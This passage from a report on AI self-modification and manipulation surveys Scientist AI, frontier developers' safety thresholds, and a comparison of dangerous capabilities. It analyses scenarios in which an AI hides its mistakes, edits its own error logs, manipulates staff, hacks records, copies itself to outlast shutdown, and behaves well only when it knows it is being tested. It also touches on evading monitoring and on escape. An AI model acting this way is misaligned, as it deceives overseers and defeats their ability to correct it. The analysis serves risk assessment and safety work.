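But an AI can get much of this benefit without access to the outside world. Gwern's own example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself in a simulated game. Similarly, developers can let an AI choose its training examples in an isolated system, test the result and give customers a version that can't change itself.

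The economic argument also depends on the job. Having a person approve each trade would ruin a high-speed trading firm. But if a company takes three months to train a model, a person who spends one day deciding whether to release it adds only about 1% to the total time. Companies can use AI as a tool for a few slow, important decisions without losing much time, even if they use agents for everything else. The person deciding may still not understand the tool's output.

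### Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal is Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to have no preference about what happens in the world. It would explain what it observes and estimate how likely things are, without pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues propose using it for scientific research, as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems, and as a safer way to help build smarter AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and aims to limit the first two while increasing the third. In this report's terms, that means limiting access, removing the motive to misuse it, and keeping the capability.

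*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training might achieve this. A program labels most of the training text as things that somebody said. If a company's website says that a supplement cures colds, the training data records only that the company made the claim. The AI then has to estimate whether the claim is true, and it may conclude that the company wanted to sell supplements. It learns about persuasion as something people do, without practising it.

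Second, the training never rewards a prediction for its effects, such as pleasing users. The Scientist AI is supposed to learn only from a fixed dataset. If one of its forecasts changes an election, the developers may add the result to the data for a later version, but they may not use it to favour forecasts that produce results they prefer.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) then set a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor:

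probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If we group all the predictors that training could start from by how well they fit the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the factor by which training could increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If *C* were 100 million, the limit would be 10%, which is not reassuring. These numbers are invented, and the paper does not calculate real ones.

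The case for a small *R* is that a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to get a dangerous plan past its guardrail, and few predictors would do that by chance. The case for a small *C* is that training doesn't reward predictors for causing harm or any other effect. The second claim matters more, because training is a powerful search and might favour dangerous predictors for some unforeseen reason. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely but don't prove it. They also list requirements for a program to label the data but don't provide a finished one.

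Even if the argument succeeds, the Scientist AI would still have both abilities. Suppose someone asks which of ten messages would be most likely to make a certain official approve a payment. A system that understands people well and answers honestly would pick a good one, and the user could send it. Someone could also ask which of ten changes to a training program would produce the strongest model. The guardrail might block an answer to either question, but the safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

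Users would give up a good deal. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* makes clear that the predictor is not an assistant, because nobody trains it to act or hold a conversation. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build the system, now describes agentic extensions as a direction of its research, which suggests that it also sees a need for systems that act. It plans to put any agency in readable code around the predictor and have the guardrail check each action.

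The project has grown quickly since it began with $40 million from philanthropists. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini. A guardrail is a sensible first test because it needs to predict harm well but doesn't have to write emails or run a business. It will be harder to show that the approach can match ordinary models on general work.

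### The model and its deployment

The basic skills behind both concerns are part of the model itself. A developer can measure how well the model writes training code or changes people's minds, but probably can't remove either skill without making it much less useful. The model's propensity to modify itself or manipulate people also comes largely from training, although memories and instructions can change it later.

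Whether an AI can use its programming skill on itself depends mostly on how it is deployed. One copy of a model could translate leaflets for a hospital, with no memory and no access to its scaffold, while another copy of the same model edits training code at the company that made it. Self-modification would be a minor concern at the hospital and a serious one at the company.

Restricting how the AI is deployed also helps prevent manipulation, but less than it helps prevent self-modification. A developer can keep the AI away from people who control money or safeguards, or limit what it may send them. But the hospital's patients still have to read the leaflets the AI writes. For most products, the developer therefore has to rely more on the model having little tendency to manipulate, and on people or software that check what it writes.

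None of these limits on access holds once a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone with enough computing power can then retrain the model, give it a memory and connect it to the public. Before publishing the weights, the developer would have to consider what the model could do with access that the developer's own products would never give it.

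## Which abilities do developers and regulators watch?

Large AI developers publish policies that list the dangerous abilities they look for in new models. Many of these policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such policies. Six cover AI that does AI research, but only two, from Google DeepMind and the chipmaker Nvidia, cover manipulation.

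The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers both self-modification and manipulation. A company that signs it agrees to assess four risks from its most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model, and the code lists self-improvement among the possible causes. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

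The companies revise their policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI sets out its own policy in the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, and explains how it meets European and Californian law in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026.

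In August, Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had begun rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after a new model, Astra, came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach that threshold. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on rules for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risks of a training run.

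| Document | Self-improvement | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025, under revision) | Two thresholds, High and Critical | Dropped in April 2025 |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Part of loss of control, which has three tiers | Listed, but without tiers |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) | Thresholds for automating and for accelerating AI research | One threshold, which the company calls exploratory |
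| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) | One threshold, for automated research | No threshold |
| EU code of practice | Part of loss of control; each company sets its own tiers | Listed; each company sets its own tiers |

### Thresholds for self-improvement

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

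OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model that reaches the High level. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

The second Critical test is easier to check than the first, but it gives a late warning. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would make as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 rate before a model met the test. The first test could give an earlier warning, but nobody knows how to apply it. An essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the framework doesn't define a superhuman research scientist or the safeguards that would be good enough at Critical. The essay also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator when OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

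Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate thresholds for automating AI research and for accelerating it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists neither as reached. The April 2026 revision put AI research in the same part of the framework as misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a model crosses a threshold, the framework calls for tighter security and for safeguards on its deployment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review, calls the revision an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

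Anthropic's threshold covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to assess. It also chose AI research because faster progress there could make all the other dangers on its list develop very quickly, a concern I. J. Good raised in 1965.

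If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic commits to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems. It also promises ambitious security projects, systematic tests of the model's behaviour, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic makes these commitments whatever its competitors do.

The policy also recommends standards for the whole industry that are much stricter than what Anthropic commits to on its own. For example, a developer should be able to show that even its chief executive could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards alone, because it thinks that if careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. But if one of its models crosses the threshold when no competitor is close behind, Anthropic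 says it will delay development until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

The EU code leaves the threshold for self-improvement to each company, which must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control combine research skill with skill at avoiding detection. In the second tier, a model does long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. In the third, it is better than the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading control.

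### The history of one threshold

Anthropic (2026) has redefined its threshold for AI research several times. It added the first version in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said it was getting harder to be confident and the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

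Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new threshold was AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to do. In April, Anthropic said it meant the pace. In its example, a company each year trains with 3 times as much computing power and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace would mean making two years' gains in one, or 81 times. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient.

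METR published its first review of this work in May, covering Anthropic's February risk report. It found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the report. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

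In July, Anthropic changed the definition again to exclude a case in which AI makes research much faster but overall progress stays level because new ideas are harder to find. It excluded this case because the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. In the same update, Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. In the public version, the company put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, and in the private version it put the figure just below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic added in the private version that the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but that it was plausible the company had passed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative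 than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the "early warning threshold". Anthropic's policy does not use that name, but METR seems to mean the policy's test for a doubled pace.

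That same week, according to Cotra, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

### Why nobody can say when Anthropic crossed it

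Anthropic, METR and Cotra had no major disagreement about the facts. All three thought the pace had roughly doubled or soon would. But a threshold turns a gradual change into a yes-or-no question, and close to the threshold the answer depends on details that would hardly matter elsewhere.

One such detail is the baseline for judging the current pace. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index. They now gain 12 with AI's help, but would gain only 6 without it because the easy ideas have been used up. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the pace is only 20% faster than before. Under the July definition, the company has not crossed the threshold, because the pace must be at least double both the 6 and the 10, which means 20 points a year.

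A real acceleration can also fall short of the definition. On METR's figures, Anthropic's progress is about 1.9 times its earlier pace, but would be about 1.2 times without AI's help. AI would have multiplied the pace by only about 1.6 (1.9/1.2), well short of two. Cotra's summary of the rule mentions only the comparison with the fastest earlier pace. By that comparison, 1.9 is close enough to two that a small error could determine whether the threshold is met.

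The measurements are also too imprecise to settle it. If the earlier pace was about 15.5 points a year on the Epoch index, three months would add 7.0 points at 1.8 times that pace and 7.8 at twice that pace. A single unusually good model could hide a difference of less than a point. Anthropic could wait for more models, but if progress has doubled, six months of waiting would allow a year's worth of progress at the old rate.

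Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Once one has, any heavily redacted risk report must be reviewed by outsiders. Below the threshold, outside review is mostly optional. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can ask for a review, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed that report anyway, as part of its wider assessment. Still, Anthropic has an obvious interest in a figure just below two, even if its staff estimate it honestly.

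A company could avoid much of this by acting before it is sure. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Under that rule, Anthropic would have counted the threshold as crossed in August, since it accepted in a private report that this was plausible. The rule produces more false alarms, so it works best if the first requirements are light, such as an outside review. Anthropic similarly says in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and carry lighter requirements.

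### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion was one of the four categories in OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023. A model would have reached the Critical level if its content could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their own interests. Self-improvement was then part of a broader category called model autonomy.

In April 2025, OpenAI made self-improvement its own tracked risk category and stopped tracking persuasion. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to reverse. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on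 using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI also created research categories for abilities that might become dangerous but were not ready for thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) lists hiding abilities, evading safeguards and preventing shutdown as examples. OpenAI did not include persuasion in these categories either. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

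The old Critical level, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their interests, was a poor threshold. No experiment has come close to showing this ability, and researchers could not ethically test for it. A model could have become much more manipulative without the level requiring OpenAI to do anything. But these problems support lowering the threshold as much as removing it.

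OpenAI put harmful manipulation back on a list of risks in May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, because the EU code names it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The entry has no tiers, which is hard to reconcile with the code's requirement to define measurable tiers for each risk, although the published framework is only a summary of what OpenAI does.

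### Manipulation by users and manipulation by the AI

The lists mostly use "manipulation" to mean something people do with AI. Google DeepMind (2025) added its manipulation threshold in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations (quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The framework puts manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's definition covers influence operations, election interference and other organised campaigns. The EU code is broader, because it includes attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations.

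An AI that misled its supervisors would mostly come under headings other than manipulation. Google DeepMind tracks stealth and a model's awareness of its own situation. One of OpenAI's examples for the second tier of loss of control is a model that can insert software flaws that survive expert review.

Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation, but it has one for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage. It expects that threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate how its successors are trained or the evidence about their safety. To show that such a model is safe, a developer would probably need evidence that it has little tendency to deceive or manipulate users.

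Anthropic also warns that by the time AI automates research, it may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, so reviewers should then consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Reviewers could therefore suspect a model of manipulation because it crossed the research threshold, even though Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation itself.

### Does manipulation need a threshold?

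The developers disagree partly about how much harm manipulation could do. OpenAI's legal framework describes severe harm as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A biological attack could easily reach that level, but a campaign that moved an election by half a point probably would not, because its harm would be spread over millions of people and several years. Sceptics such as Karnofsky also doubt that AI will ever be persuasive enough to cause harm on this scale. Google DeepMind and the EU code treat the possibility as serious enough to list manipulation beside weapons, though Google DeepMind's threshold requires severe harm.

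OpenAI's case for usage rules is strongest for organised campaigns. Suppose 500 fake accounts each ask a chatbot for a mild post about the same invented scandal. A test of the model before release might not flag any single post, but a monitoring team that can compare accounts could spot the pattern. Anthropic gives no specific reason for leaving manipulation out of its policy, saying only that the policy focuses on catastrophic risks and that its usage policy and research on social effects deal with other concerns.

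Usage rules don't help much once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can't see what people do with them. The rules also don't address an AI that misleads its own developer's staff, because the staff aren't breaking any rule by talking to it.

Manipulation is also hard to measure. In Google DeepMind's experiments, a model's influence varied by topic and country, so a model could cross a threshold in one setting and stay far below it in another. Google DeepMind (2026) calls its threshold exploratory, and the threshold includes no number for a "substantial" change in belief.

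But automated research is also hard to measure, and all three companies have thresholds for it. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its definition and still can't say for certain whether it has crossed the threshold. So poor measurement can't be the only reason the companies treat the two abilities differently. They seem more willing to accept a vague threshold for an ability that could make every other danger arrive sooner.

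Developers could also set a threshold for manipulation before better persuasion experiments are available. The EU code lets companies define tiers partly by propensity, so a developer could base a tier on how often a model misleads reviewers about work whose faults the testers already know. Testers could run that check on every new model without trying to persuade members of the public.

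## Which capabilities would change the risk most?

Self-modification and manipulation are two of the abilities that could make a general-purpose AI dangerous. An AI might also break into computer systems, work alone for weeks, copy itself to other machines or help someone make a biological weapon. If one of these abilities would change the risk more than the others, developers should probably test for it first and spend more on guarding against it.

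### What three lists include

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine abilities that could contribute to harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six "tripwires", abilities that should oblige a developer to have strong safeguards in place even if they are costly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) addresses the narrower question of what an AI would need before it could permanently take power from people.

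| Ability | Shevlane and colleagues | Karnofsky | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Listed | Two tripwires | Not named |
| Helping to make weapons | Listed | Two tripwires, for chemical and biological weapons | Not named |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Listed, with deception as a separate entry | One tripwire, for much cheaper persuasion | One of several skills that would be enough |
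| AI research | Listed | One tripwire | Not named, but scientific research would be enough |
| Long autonomous work | Listed as long-horizon planning | Planning suggested for later | Planning required |
| Strategy | Listed as political strategy | Not a tripwire | Awareness of how power works required |
| Awareness of being tested | Listed | Evading oversight suggested for later | Not required |
| Self-replication | Listed | Not a tripwire | Not named |

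None of the lists includes an AI editing its own memory or scaffold, the most common kind of self-modification in 2026. Shevlane and colleagues' entry for AI development covers building new systems and adapting other models.

Karnofsky's list is shorter because he included an ability only if it might arrive fairly soon, testers could in principle measure it, and cheap safeguards might not be enough. The ability also needed a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller chance of causing more than $100 billion. These criteria exclude fraud, for example. AI could make fraud much easier, but after the first incidents banks might spend more on detecting it, using the same kind of AI, before losses grew that large.

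One biological tripwire is an AI that could guide someone with a college education, but no special expertise, through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The persuasion tripwire is an AI that changes far more votes per dollar than existing methods. Karnofsky included it partly as a warning sign, because such an AI might later be able to manipulate its developer's staff. By 2025, he thought people worried too much about persuasion, according to his interview with 80,000 Hours.

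In Carlsmith's account, the AI must meet three conditions. It must outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy or persuasion, it must make and carry out plans, and it must understand fairly accurately what it could gain from having power over people. An AI that was hopeless at persuasion could still meet the first condition through engineering, but in this account nothing can replace planning or an understanding of power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that the AI must also know whether it is in training or in use.

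These conditions apply to an AI that acts for itself. When a person misuses an AI, the person can do the planning. Shevlane and colleagues also point out that users, hired workers or other AI systems can supply an ability the AI lacks. For example, a patient, well-organised criminal who can't program needs only an AI that can hack.

### Where the other abilities stand

Hacking has advanced quickly. Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but that is now about 1,400 flaws a year, up from fewer than 700. By September, OpenAI had also judged that its Astra model reached the company's critical threshold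 for cyberattacks.

METR measures long autonomous work by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. By early March, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

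That estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the available tasks. None of the roughly 230 tasks would take a person more than 30 hours (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though they barely affect how fast the horizons grow. Growth in the horizons is also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

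Estimates based on real work are much lower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolation implied that in September the best model should complete tasks 26.7 hours long 80% of the time. That length was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

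The comparison is not quite fair, because some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone to fulfill. Anthropic's models may also be well ahead of the others, and Naam had little data on them. But other tests of real work also found weaknesses. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

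Much of the gap seems to depend on whether software can check the result. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

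An AI may be able to run long hacking operations on its own well before it can do the same with political strategy. It can practise hacking with clear feedback, because a break-in either works or it doesn't. A plan to gain political influence takes months to play out, and even then it may be unclear why it worked.

To self-replicate, as Shevlane and colleagues describe it, an AI would have to break out of the computers it runs on, earn money, rent other computers and operate many more AI systems there. Agents escaped containment in 2026, in incidents that Bengio has described, but escape is only the first step. If each step had a 50% chance of success, an AI would complete all four about 6% of the time, and at 90% each, about 66% of the time. The full ability could therefore appear quite suddenly after the separate skills had improved for years.

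Awareness of being tested is hard to measure because a model that has it may hide it. In the experiment on OpenAI's o3, the model's honesty changed sharply with what it believed its grader rewarded. This suggests that if a model worked out for itself when it was being graded, it might behave well in tests and much worse in use.

Nobody can safely test whether an AI helps novices make and release a biological weapon by asking them to do it. Karnofsky suggests having novices use an AI to work on a harmless microbe that poses similar difficulties, and comparing them with a group that has no AI. A model that answers written questions about dangerous pathogens may still be far from guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work.

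### Substitutes, speed and repair

An ability adds less danger if something else can do the same job, if the harm comes slowly enough for people to respond, or if they can repair the damage. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Ability | Main way it adds risk | Possible substitute | Time before harm | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modification, including AI research | Increases other abilities; can weaken checks | Human researchers, who are slower | Often months, but a change can disable a safeguard at once | Usually, if the developer kept the old version and nobody has copied the new one |
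| Manipulation | Harms people directly; weakens human review | Payment, threats or a stolen password | Minutes with one person, months with the public | Opinions often drift back, but money may be gone |
| Hacking | Does direct harm; weakens safeguards | Paying or tricking an insider | Minutes to weeks | Backups can restore systems, but stolen secrets stay stolen |
| Long autonomous work | Lets an AI use its other abilities without help | A patient person | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
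| Self-replication | Weakens shutdown | Someone who steals or publishes the weights | Days or longer | Very difficult once copies have spread |
| Awareness of being tested | Weakens testing | Advance warning of a test | None until the AI is in use | Often, if someone notices in time |
| Strategic planning | Makes other abilities more effective | A human accomplice | Months or years | Harder as more people come to depend on the AI |
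| Help with biological weapons | Does direct harm | A willing expert, though few exist | Months to prepare, days to spread | No |

Biological weapons could do the most irreversible damage of anything in this table. Karnofsky estimates that a successful attack could cost trillions of dollars, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. He cites an estimate of $10 billion for NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, so it would take a hundred attacks of that size to do $1 trillion in damage. But better controls on laboratory supplies, such as made-to-order DNA, might reduce the biological danger without any change to the AI.

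Damage from a power-seeking AI would also be harder to repair, because the AI would try to stop people from correcting the problem. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is difficult to clean up but isn't trying to spread. This resistance to correction is why self-replication is so serious, even though making a copy harms nobody by itself.

Manipulation has the most substitutes. An AI that needs a password can trick someone into revealing it, but it might also buy the password or find a flaw that makes it unnecessary. A developer who made an AI unable to manipulate people would still have to guard against these other methods. Self-modification has a substitute too, since developers will keep improving their models even if the models can't help. The AI's help mainly changes how long everyone has to prepare.

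### One ability at a time

Suppose a medical supplier uses an AI to manage deliveries. The AI is good at ordinary office work, and an employee reviews its work every hour. But training has also taught it to try to keep its recorded error rate low, even by hiding mistakes. Without any of the abilities in question, it might describe a late delivery as "rescheduled". The employee would notice when comparing the order with the hospital's complaint.

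Now keep everything about this AI the same and add one ability.

| Added ability | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Self-modification | It removes the part of its scaffold that records errors |
| Manipulation | It convinces the employee that the complaints come from a known fault at the hospital |
| Hacking | It changes delivery records on a server it has no permission to use |
| Long autonomous work | It keeps hundreds of records consistent with a false one for weeks |
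| Self-replication | A copy on a rented computer keeps placing orders after the supplier shuts down the original |
| Awareness of being tested | It reports every error during an inspection and hides them afterwards |
| Strategic planning | It gets the supplier to rely on it so heavily that shutting it down would stop deliveries |
| Help with biological weapons | Nothing changes in its own behaviour, but a malicious employee could use it to plan an attack |

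Self-modification, manipulation and hacking would all leave an error uncorrected here, but the supplier would need a different safeguard for each. It could keep the error log where the AI can't edit it, have a second person call the hospital, and secure the server.

Self-replication and strategic planning change the outcome more. If the AI had either one, the supplier could discover the problem and still be unable to stop it without serious losses. But both are much harder for the AI than changing one record, and the hourly check gives the employee many chances to notice.

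Unlike the other abilities, self-modification could also have a slower effect, because an AI that could train a better version of itself might gain some of the abilities it lacks. The supplier's AI has neither the computing power nor the permission to do this. An AI doing research at a large AI company may have both, so adding self-modification would matter much more there.

### Abilities in combination

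Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous abilities. The nine abilities they list form 36 pairs, some much more dangerous than others.

Hacking and long autonomous work are especially dangerous together. An AI with both abilities could find a flaw, enter a network, learn its layout and continue for days without help. An AI that can only hack may find a flaw and show a person how to use it, but the person has to do the rest. Without the ability to hack, an AI that can work for a long time stays within the accounts it has permission to use.

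The pair would also stop the number of experts from limiting the number of attacks. If an attack takes an expert a week, a criminal group with five experts can attack five organisations a week. If the group could run 200 copies of an AI that did the same work at the same speed, it could attack 200. The attacks could overwhelm defenders even if they were no cleverer than before.

Manipulation and hacking also make each other more effective. An AI might persuade a receptionist to open a file to gain initial access, then use a software flaw to reach the payroll system. Either training the staff or repairing the flaw would stop this attack, but the AI could then look for another employee or another flaw.

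Awareness of being tested is the more worrying capability to combine with self-modification. A developer may retest an AI after every change and restore the previous version if something has gone wrong, but this works only if the tests detect the problem. An AI that recognises the tests could keep passing them while its behaviour elsewhere got worse, and the developer would keep approving bad versions.

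Self-replication would also undermine retesting, because a copy running on someone else's computers could keep changing itself, and the developer could not test it or restore an earlier version.

Some pairs of capabilities add little to the risk. A skilled persuader who also knows how to make a biological weapon could perhaps talk a laboratory into filling a suspicious order, but a determined attacker without that skill might find a careless laboratory instead. Combinations matter most when an AI acts alone, because a capable person directing the AI would already supply one of the two capabilities in many pairs.

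### Automated AI research first

Karnofsky puts automated AI research first because it could bring the other abilities with it. He estimates that each top frontier AI research team has at most a few hundred researchers and engineers. An AI that could replace them might be like adding hundreds of thousands more. Models could then become much better at hacking, persuasion and weapons research before anyone had prepared safeguards. New training methods might also make AI more likely to develop dangerous goals. A lead of a few months could give one company or country far stronger AI than everyone else.

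Karnofsky also expects AI to automate research on AI before it automates most other research, because companies want this ability, experiments give results quickly, and little of the work is physical. Progress in AI research could therefore give early warning of similar progress in fields such as robotics.

Some of this acceleration is now measurable. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a trial in which people used an AI to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a single task with an easily measured result, but METR also estimates that overall progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation would put full recursive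 self-improvement less than a year away, though he says the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

The weak point in the argument is the claim that better AI research brings every other capability. It will probably bring better hacking, because software can check whether an attack worked. It may do less for persuasion, which an AI might have to practise on real people, or for biology, where some knowledge comes only from slow laboratory work. METR also found that models designed no useful tests, which suggests that parts of AI research will remain difficult to automate for some time.

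Still, automated research would justify much of Karnofsky's concern if it led to just one or two of the most dangerous abilities. Autonomous hacking alone, for example, would leave developers less time to secure their own systems.

### Hacking first

Others would put hacking first because it is already a danger. Companies can repair software that attackers can already exploit without first settling the debate about recursive self-improvement. Hacking can also defeat the safeguards against other abilities. An AI that breaks out of a restricted computer gains access its developer meant to withhold, and someone who steals a model's weights can remove its training to refuse harmful requests. Karnofsky adds that stealing one generation of weights might make it easier to steal the next.

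In 2026, a hacking incident involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？*, argue that such incidents result from poor security, and that calling a model "runaway" shifts responsibility from the company to its product.

They have a point about responsibility, and an incident caused by poor security is weak evidence that the AI was exceptionally skilled. But that doesn't make the danger much smaller, because many hospitals, schools and local governments also have poor security. An AI with ordinary hacking skill could do a great deal of damage there.

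A better reason not to put hacking first is that defenders can use the same skill. An AI that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker, who can repair it for everyone. Karnofsky thought his case that the damage could be very high was weaker for hacking than for some of the other dangers. He thought AI might help defenders at least as much as attackers, but was less confident about this in the short run, when organisations might not install repairs fast enough.

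### Aims and deployment first

It is also possible to put no ability first. Carlsmith's argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity has six premises, and only the first is about what AI systems will be able to do. The others are that:

- people will have strong incentives to build and use such systems;
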